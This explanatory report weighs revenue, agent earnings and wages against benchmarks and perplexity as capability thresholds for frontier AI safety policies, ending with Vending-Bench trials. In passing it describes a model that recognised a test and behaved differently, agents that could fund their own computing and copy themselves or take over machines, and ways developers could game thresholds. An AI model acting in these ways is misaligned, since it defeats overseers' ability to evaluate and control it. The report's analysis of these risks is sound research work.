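# Revenue and wages as capability thresholds for frontier AI

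## What is a capability threshold, and why set one in money?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by adding safeguards or halting a release. These thresholds apply to frontier models, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition is relative, so a model no longer counts as frontier once better ones appear. OpenAI's latest GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are current examples.

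Developers and lawmakers worry about AI capabilities that could cause or enable severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, mounting cyberattacks or automating AI research. Developers mostly test for these capabilities, but the tests quickly stop being useful. A regulator could also look for evidence in what an AI company earns, what an AI agent earns by itself, what people charge for work that AI can now do, or what happens to pay and jobs.

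### What a threshold sets off

Developers write their thresholds into frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a company commits to test for certain dangerous abilities and says how it will respond if it finds them. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets typical capability thresholds. A model crosses one of them when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic then applies filters that block dangerous requests, controls who is exempt from the filters, and secures the model against theft. Anthropic considers another threshold crossed if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at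 the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. For that threshold it recommends much stricter safeguards, including restraints on its own staff and chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet all of these recommendations alone, because it thinks the world might be less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued.

A compute threshold is instead set at an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations in a class with stricter duties. Koessler and colleagues like compute as a first filter because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. But it is a poor proxy for danger, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released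 that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed models that, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), advanced the frontier.

Risk thresholds directly limit what people care about, the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use them routinely. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI equivalent might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. But nobody can estimate that number reliably, because AI lacks the long track record and well-understood ways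 of failing that aviation has.

Most frameworks have therefore settled on a compromise. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would push risk past that limit, and base their decisions mainly on those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise finds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to actual hazards than compute is. It also concedes that capability alone doesn't reflect the circumstances in which people will use it.

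### Why benchmarks make poor thresholds

All of this assumes that someone can tell when a model has the ability. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the matter. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

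Capability is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on which random guessing earns 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly could not score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. No model would reach a threshold of 95% on MMLU, and a threshold of 85% would have been crossed in 2023 and been useless since.

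Harder tests delay the problem, but someone has to write the tasks, pay experts to attempt them and check the answers, and models improve in the meantime.

Benchmark tasks are also self-contained. Each comes with instructions and materials, and the grader knows what a right answer looks like. Anyone carrying out a real attack or research project must first work out what the problem is, and then deal with missing information, uncooperative people and mistakes that surface weeks later. A high score may therefore overstate what a model can do in the world, but it may also understate it if the test withholds tools or helpers that a real user would have. Some developers run more realistic tests in which novices act out the steps of an attack, with and without a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes this design for biological weapons. The difference in success between the two groups is the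 model's uplift. Such trials are slow, and a company that releases models every few months cannot easily run one for each.

Benchmark scores rank models fairly well, but they do not measure the size of the gaps between them. No one knows whether a rise from 40% to 44% is the same amount of progress as a rise from 86% to 90%. This matters much more for a threshold than for a leaderboard, because a developer wants to know how close it is to the threshold and how much room to leave. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin of scaling as a safety buffer, but the company later admitted that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

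Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to repair the scale by pooling tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model, so hard new tests can take over from worn-out ones. It borrows the statistics of human exams. Each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and the method looks for the values that best fit all the known scores through

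score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. With *α* equal to 1, a model that scores 50% sits level with the benchmark, one that scores 90% sits 2.2 units above it, and one that scores 99% sits 4.6 units above. So the index treats the climb from 90% to 99% as slightly longer than the climb from 50% to 90%. That may be right, but it follows from the choice of curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

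### The search for a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't require an exam.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. During pretraining the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. During reinforcement learning it practices tasks such as coding and mathematics, and the training process rewards success. Perplexity describes the result of pretraining. To compute it, one takes *N* tokens of text that the model has never seen and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average

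*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*,

and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, which is why people also call the loss "log-perplexity." A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing each time between two equally likely continuations. Lower is better.

OpenAI published this number for 13 of its models, all tested on the same unseen text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and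 has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders argued more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

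Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but a flawed basis for a limit. The main objection is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

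| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | nearly equal, 0.902 to 0.904 | 127, 142.5, 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130, 133, 140 |

A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Kaplan says that loss tends to set a floor under a model's abilities but no ceiling over them. A safety threshold needs a ceiling, because a developer that wants to release a model has to show that it *lacks* some dangerous ability, and cannot do so by pointing to a high loss.

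Kaplan also fears that limiting pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on pre-training perplexity, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover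 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would still welcome a cap as part of a wider set of limits. However, they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

Kaplan would track a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index, along with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would again rely heavily on benchmarks, which saturate and whose scores may not be evenly spaced. As of early December 2026, the two companies had presented their data but had not agreed on a measure.

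### Four sums of money

Money has some properties that benchmarks lack. It has a true zero and equal steps, so $200 is twice $100, and it has no maximum score. Buyers also keep bringing new work to market, with the messy details that a test designer would have removed. A dollar is still not a unit of ability, since equal steps in dollars need not be equal steps in what a model can do. But people already use money to describe AI progress. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects, and a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied a definition of artificial general intelligence to a profit figure.

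"Money" here covers four different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Suppose a firm would pay a human translator $600 for a manual, and an AI model can do the job to the same standard. The firm might buy access to the model and pay its developer $4. Or an AI agent might win the job on a freelance site for $150, spend $4 on computing and keep $146. (The prices are invented.)

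| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer revenue | What customers pay an AI company for access to its models and products | $4 |
| Agent earnings | What an AI system makes by acting for itself in a real or simulated market, net of its costs | $146, if the agent sells the work |
| Wage value | What clients would pay people for the tasks an AI system completes at an acceptable quality | $600 |
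| Changes in wages and employment | How pay and jobs move in the economy as firms adopt AI | Nothing, until enough clients stop hiring translators |

The model's ability is the same in every row. Competition between developers sets the $4, the agent's skill at finding and pricing work affects the $146, and the $600 reflects the market for human translators. The last row depends on how quickly firms change their habits.

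### What a good threshold has to do

A measure can serve as a threshold only if it rises with danger. The rise need not be smooth, but near the threshold a more dangerous model should score higher. Otherwise, the threshold will either miss a harmful model or burden a harmless one. There are also different kinds of danger, and a measure has to be checked against each one separately. It might track a model's ability to do AI research quite closely but tell us almost nothing about the risk from biological weapons.

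The warning has to come before deployment, including deployment inside the company, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. A measure that starts at public release comes too late for models already in use internally. 机器之心 counts three unreleased internal models on Anthropic's December charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the strongest one Anthropic was selling.

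Readings should be comparable between developers and from year to year. Perplexity readings are not yet comparable between developers, because each company computes them on its own text and in its own units. Outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights. The Epoch index has a milder form of this problem. Anthropic's internal version adds many private benchmarks, and according to the web notes *Epoch AI*, its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Comparing sums of money requires adjusting for inflation and for price differences between places and products.

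Developers could also game a threshold. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company that trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it escapes any perplexity threshold, though it stays almost as useful. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. A developer could game a threshold set in money by changing its prices or moving income between products, without changing the model.

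Finally, outsiders have to be able to check the measurement. For perplexity, Larsen and colleagues think this would require technical auditors to read a company's training code and datasets, and Kaplan has proposed placing independent auditors inside the labs. Some money figures are easier to check because accountants already examine company revenue and government statisticians already collect wage data. Wage value is harder to verify, since someone has to judge whether a client would have accepted the work.

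## Does a developer's revenue show what its models can do?

Developer revenue is the easiest of the four sums to find. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in the autumn of 2026 as it prepared to go public, and the press gets OpenAI's quarterly figures through investors. The best-known argument that such figures show what models can do comes from the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, and it starts from how small the figures were.

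### The argument from missing revenue

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, wanted to explain why AI companies earned so little when their models did so well on tests. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. Firms would find an AI that could do everything such a worker does easier to take on than a new employee.
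3. Firms would therefore soon spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
4. In fact the developers' revenue is about four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) too small, so the models must lack abilities that human workers have.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. An AI worker could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because an employer can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that wanted another copy of a proven AI worker would avoid this risk. Patel borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, without firms needing decades to adapt to them.

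Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task, whereas a human assistant learns it from a few corrections.

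If a complete substitute for knowledge workers would bring in trillions, and nobody is earning trillions, then nobody is selling one. But a safety threshold based on revenue requires a different inference, that low revenue means a model lacks some particular ability. Patel sets the bar at fully automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and a model could fall far short of that and still be very good at finding flaws in software.

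The gap has also shrunk quickly. If "tens of trillions" means $20 trillion, that was about 800 times the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025, which was perhaps $25 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 their annualized revenue was $108 billion, and the ratio had fallen below 200. Patel had expected the models to earn hundreds of billions by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, and these two companies passed an annualized $100 billion within a year.

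### Slow adoption and scarce computing power

The usual reply to Patel is that firms take time to start using an AI system for tasks it can already do, a delay economists call a diffusion lag. Patel dismisses this explanation as "cope" that people who believe in the models use to avoid admitting what the models can't do.

That answer works for a complete substitute, which could take over a job as a new employee does. It works less well for a model that can do half of the job, because somebody has to split up the work, get the right material to the model, and decide who checks the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model work directly on a programmer's files, is an example. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), the tool reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its launch in mid-2025. Models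 could write code before that, but using the skill through a chat window was awkward, so an estimate of their coding ability based on sales in early 2025 would have been too low.

Patel could answer, correctly, that Anthropic's models also improved during those six months. Figures for business customers are ambiguous in the same way. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. These firms may have gradually learned what the models were good for, or the newer models may have been good for more. Total revenue can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require keeping a single model on sale, unchanged, and seeing whether its sales grew.

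Scarce computing power is a more serious problem for the argument, and the essay does not address it. Dwarkesh Patel discussed it in 2026 with Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. At the start of that year, OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of computing power and Anthropic had slightly less. Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt might run the equivalent of a million office workers. At $100,000 a worker, that is $100 billion a year per gigawatt.

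On these figures, the two companies together could have earned at most $400 billion a year, even if their models had been perfect office workers and they had kept no computing power for research. They use about 40% of their computing power to serve customers, which lowers the maximum to $160 billion. Their revenue at the time was about a sixth of that. So most of the gap between tens of billions and tens of trillions came from a shortage of computing power rather than of ability. The figure of a million workers per gigawatt is a guess, and Patel thought that full AGI (artificial general intelligence) would bring in several times more per gigawatt. But even if the maximum were five times higher, revenue in the trillions would still have been out of reach in early 2026.

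Computing power still seems to determine revenue. Dylan Patel expects each company to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and estimates that each megawatt serving customers currently earns $30 million to $40 million a year. At that rate, if 40 percent of 5 gigawatts served customers, those 2,000 megawatts would earn $60 billion to $80 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion, which is within that range. A developer can increase its revenue by renting another data center and selling more of the same model, without improving the model.

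### Revenue beside a capability index

Anthropic's run rate can be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pooled benchmark score from the previous section, to see how closely revenue and ability have moved together. The run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and Futurum Group lists it at intervals since January 2024. Epoch AI gives index scores up to December 2025, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports those for April 2026, and ProPakistani (2026) reports those for June.

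| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Its leading model | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | Claude 2.1 | 118 |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 134 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 |
| May–June 2026 | $47 billion | Claude Fable 5 | 161 |

Revenue fits the index surprisingly well, growing about tenfold for every 16 points in 2024, in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. Someone who knew only the revenue could have guessed the scores to within a few points. But any two quantities that rise steeply over the same period will line up like this, and Anthropic's spending on electricity would probably predict the scores just as well.

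Revenue from two companies makes a better test than revenue from one. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's quarterly revenue from its filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI has not published accounts, but *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) repeats figures that Bloomberg obtained. By those figures, OpenAI's revenue was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third, about 2.6 times the amount a year earlier.

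| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | 8.3 times |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $3.8 billion | about $6.7 billion | 1.8 times |
| Best Anthropic score | 146 | 161 | +15 |
| Best OpenAI score | 150 | 160 | +10 |

Anthropic's growth again fits the rule that revenue rises tenfold for every 16 points on the index, but OpenAI's does not. The rule would predict about 4 points of progress from OpenAI's 1.8-fold rise in revenue, and its models gained 10. In April the best OpenAI model scored two points higher than the best Anthropic one, in a quarter when Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Two points is well within the index's margin of error, so the models were about equally capable by this measure, but Anthropic had done much better with business customers.

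Part of the difference comes from accounting. 凤凰网 explains that when a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners. In a hypothetical $100 sale where the cloud company keeps $20, a developer would record $100 under the first method and $80 under the second. Run rates, which project annual revenue from a shorter period, are even less standardized. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, notes that a company may base its run rate on a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI would not disclose which it uses.

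Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model in December 2025, at 154, but Google earns most of its money from advertising. A regulator would have to decide how much of Google's revenue to attribute to the model.

In the autumn of 2026, revenue and capability were mismatched in a different way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2, but the company's revenue run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had expected. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Forlini cites, partly blamed the model's poor reception. An early tester "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was amazed by how well GPT-6.2 could operate a computer. Customers choose models based on price and how well they suit their work, so a new ability that few of them need adds little to sales, even if it is very dangerous.

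A developer's revenue can also depend on a few large customers. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them switched suppliers, revenue could suddenly drop by several percent.

### Extrapolating revenue to date advanced AI

Some forecasters think revenue is still the best guide to when AGI will arrive. Early in 2026, one of them argued from the growth of Anthropic's revenue, which had risen about tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. The forecaster thought the leading company would probably be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when someone builds AGI. If the trend holds, Anthropic will reach the bottom of that range at the end of 2026 and the top at the end of 2028, so AGI should arrive between those dates. By AGI, the forecaster meant that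 AI research would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the humans did.

Revenue has some appeal as a measure because it is harder to game than a benchmark and has an obvious end point, the size of the world economy. A company that took in $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of everything the world produces, would have to be selling something useful in almost every industry. No one knows what benchmark score would indicate such broad usefulness.

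The trend held for most of 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure a year earlier. But quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a rate that compounds to a little under fivefold a year.

Critics had expected revenue growth to slow, since fast-growing companies nearly always slow as they get bigger. They also pointed out that the leading developers' computing power roughly triples each year, so revenue can grow tenfold a year only if revenue per unit of computing power more than triples each year. If Anthropic's computing power keeps tripling, it will have about 54 gigawatts at the end of 2028. To take in $10 trillion a year, it would have to use none of that for research and earn $185 million a year per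 megawatt, compared with a high so far of about $50 million.

The projected date also depends on which company's revenue one extrapolates. If Anthropic kept growing at its rate over the year to the third quarter of 2026, its revenue would reach $10 trillion a year in the second half of 2028. At the 47% quarterly rate, it would get there in late 2029. If OpenAI kept growing at its rate over the past year, it would get there in 2032. Extrapolating the sales of Nvidia, which makes the chips, would give another date.

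A subtler objection is that the argument is circular. Hardly anyone can imagine a company earning $10 trillion by 2028 unless it has built AGI. So a person who doubts that AGI will exist by then has the same reasons to doubt the revenue forecast, and the forecast adds no new evidence. This objection seems right about the far end of the projection. But the growth that has already happened is some evidence of how useful the product has become, because very few companies have ever grown tenfold in a year when their revenue was already in the billions.

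The bottom of the range is the biggest problem for a revenue threshold. One more quarter of 47% growth would bring Anthropic's annualized revenue to $100 billion, the point from which AGI is supposed to become likely. Walmart's revenue is about seven times that. Some critics would start the range at $1 trillion or more, and others think that models not much better than today's could reach $10 trillion if firms had another ten years to put them to use. A regulator would have to choose a figure within that hundredfold range, and the revenue trend doesn't help with the choice.

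### Why the same ability can earn $40 million or $0.5 million

Revenue is price times quantity. Anthropic mostly charges by the token, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports, so the quantity is the amount of text its models process. Ability affects the price, but only as one influence among several. For a given task, the price *p* will normally lie within these limits:

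*c* ≤ *p* ≤ the smaller of *w* and (*r* + *d*).

Here *c* is the cost of running the model on the task and *w* is what a person would charge for it. The price of the next best model is *r*, and *d* is the extra a buyer would pay for work better than that model's. If no rival can do the task, only the human wage limits the price. Once an equally good rival appears, *d* falls to zero, each seller has a reason to undercut the other, and the price falls toward *c*.

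If a model can do one million tasks that would each otherwise cost $50 in labor, a sole seller might charge $40 per task, while several sellers with equally capable models might end up charging $0.50.

| | Sole seller | Several equal sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $40 | $0.50 |
| Revenue from one million tasks | $40 million | $0.5 million |
| Saving for buyers | $10 million | $49.5 million |
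| Labor replaced | $50 million | $50 million |

The model has the same capabilities in both columns, but a revenue threshold of $10 million would cover it only in the first.

Lower prices attract more work, but at $0.50 a task, sellers would need 80 million tasks to take in $40 million. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how strongly buyers respond to price, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. A 1% price cut raised use by slightly more than 1% in the short run, so revenue hardly changed. That estimate is for ordinary price changes, and an 80-fold cut might have a very different effect. The paper also found that leading models quickly lost their places, as one would expect if sellers can't keep prices high for long.

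The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports that a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions was falling 40-fold a year, with rates for other tasks and score levels ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. Total revenue has still risen, because customers use far more tokens and keep moving to newer, more expensive models.

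Price competition also affected developers' revenue in 2026. In a filing that Nolan quotes, Anthropic estimates that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue per token fell even though some of the reductions came with new, better versions of its models. OpenAI's sales recovered in the third quarter, growing by nearly 50% with the help of "aggressive price cuts," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

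Revenue leaves out consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid above the actual price. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson measured it in 2025 by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. The average was $98, which came to $97 billion for all US users over 2024. The main developers earned about $7 billion from those tools in the United States that year. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts the surplus at $172 billion a year. These surveys are rough, because most don't require anyone to actually give up the tool, and people may value a chatbot as much for companionship as for its skill. But even if the surplus were half as large as estimated, most of the value would still be missing from developers' revenue.

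Businesses also seem to keep a large share of the value. Dylan Patel argues that Meta and the trading firm Jane Street, both large buyers of AI, gain far more from the models than the developers earn in profit. He gives no figures, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast on which he spoke, but his claim is what one would expect from the pricing argument.

Market power has the opposite effect. Dylan Patel estimates that computing power costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and that anyone can earn a little more than this by running a freely available model. Anthropic has earned up to $50 million per megawatt. Part of the difference pays for research. The rest is a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep the company in the business, and Anthropic collects it because its models are better than the free ones. If the free models caught up, the rent would disappear even though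 Claude's abilities had not changed. Revenue therefore depends heavily on a developer's *lead* over its rivals, while a safety threshold has to respond to ability itself. Two equally dangerous models in close competition may bring in less revenue than one alone.

Investors can also distort revenue by subsidizing prices. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI once lost money on every request it served with GPT-4. By 2026 serving customers had become very profitable, but OpenAI as a whole still had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. A company with that much outside money can charge low prices to win customers from its rivals. When it does, its revenue partly reflects its investors' willingness to keep funding losses. Advertising, which OpenAI is expanding quickly, earns money from users' attention, regardless of what its models can do.

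### Models that earn nothing

Some capable models earn their developers almost no revenue. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model. It scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the 144 scored by Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had begun selling three months earlier. A firm that rents out Kimi on its own machines keeps most or all of the income. Such competition also holds prices down. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. A criminal who runs the model on a private computer pays no AI company, so the use that most worries regulators would not appear in any company's revenue.

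Revenue also doesn't reflect models a developer has built but not released, such as the three internal models on Anthropic's December charts. If a developer holds a model back because it seems too dangerous, ranking models by revenue puts it below safer ones that are on sale. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models off the market for part of 2026, and their revenue per megawatt stalled as rivals caught up with the models they did sell.

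Internal use matters most for one danger, the automation of AI research. A developer earns no revenue from using its best model as a research assistant. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading companies already spend about 60% of their computing power on research and training. He expects the share to grow because reaching the next model faster is worth more to them than today's sales. He believes the shift had begun by the autumn of 2026, since Anthropic kept adding computing power every month while its monthly revenue gains leveled off. The price cuts in Anthropic's filing could also explain some of that leveling off. But if Patel is right, revenue growth may slow just as AI starts to do more of the research.

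## Can an AI agent's own earnings serve as a test?

An agent's own earnings seem to reflect its abilities more closely than its developer's revenue does, because the agent has to find the work, do it and get paid. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test of this kind in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers.

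The original Turing test tests whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation, while Suleyman wanted to know what an AI can get done. A pass would mark what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between chatbots and AGI at which AI could do most of a company's work under a few human managers. It wouldn't establish his further claim that such a system could also help win elections or hack into rivals' core systems. Running an online shop and hacking both take planning and persistence, but a model could be very good at breaking into computers and hopeless at retail.

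In 2023 Suleyman guessed that a system like this might be only two years away. He was still waiting for one in January 2026. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he restated the test that month and added that the agent must make the money legally. Published trials have mostly used far smaller sums, and most of the agents have lost money.

### Paying for its own computing

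People who evaluate AI autonomy care about whether an agent can cover its own computing costs, a much lower bar than $1 million. Normally a developer or a customer pays for the machines a model runs on. Break-even matters for safety in a way that most dollar figures don't, because an agent that earned more than its computing costs could in principle keep running after everyone had stopped paying for it, and could spend the surplus on more copies of itself.

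An earnings test doesn't measure a fixed level of ability, because an agent could pass it just by becoming cheaper to run. An agent that took over other people's machines wouldn't need an income at all.

Andon Labs is the small company behind most of the trials below. According to the podcast summary *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), its founders first tested models for dangerous capabilities for Anthropic, then decided to build a public benchmark around the simplest business they could think of.

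### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, and announced by email that it was closing the business. It then sent an emergency complaint about unauthorized fees.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for one year. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final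 bank balance, usually averaged over five runs.

The best score has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. In February 2026, Futurism reported a score of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 by September and that Gemini 4 Carbon reached $16,484 in November.

The leading score climbs as models improve, but individual models don't always follow this trend. Claude Fable 5 scored five points above Opus 4.7 on the Epoch index, but its successor, Fable 5.1, made only $5,422 on Vending-Bench 2, about half of Opus 4.7's $10,937. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. It identified the situation as a test and recalled details of the paper about it. When a supplier went bust, it treated this as a possible trap. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than it needed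 to for the same goods. Andon thinks this caution explains only part of the poor score, but a low balance can reflect a model's assumptions about the test as well as its trading ability.

These balances leave out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives that cost at the prices developers charge outside customers, so it is possible to work out what each agent really earned:

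| Model | Final balance | Computing cost per run | Earnings after computing and the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three would pay for their own computing many times over, if the customers were real.

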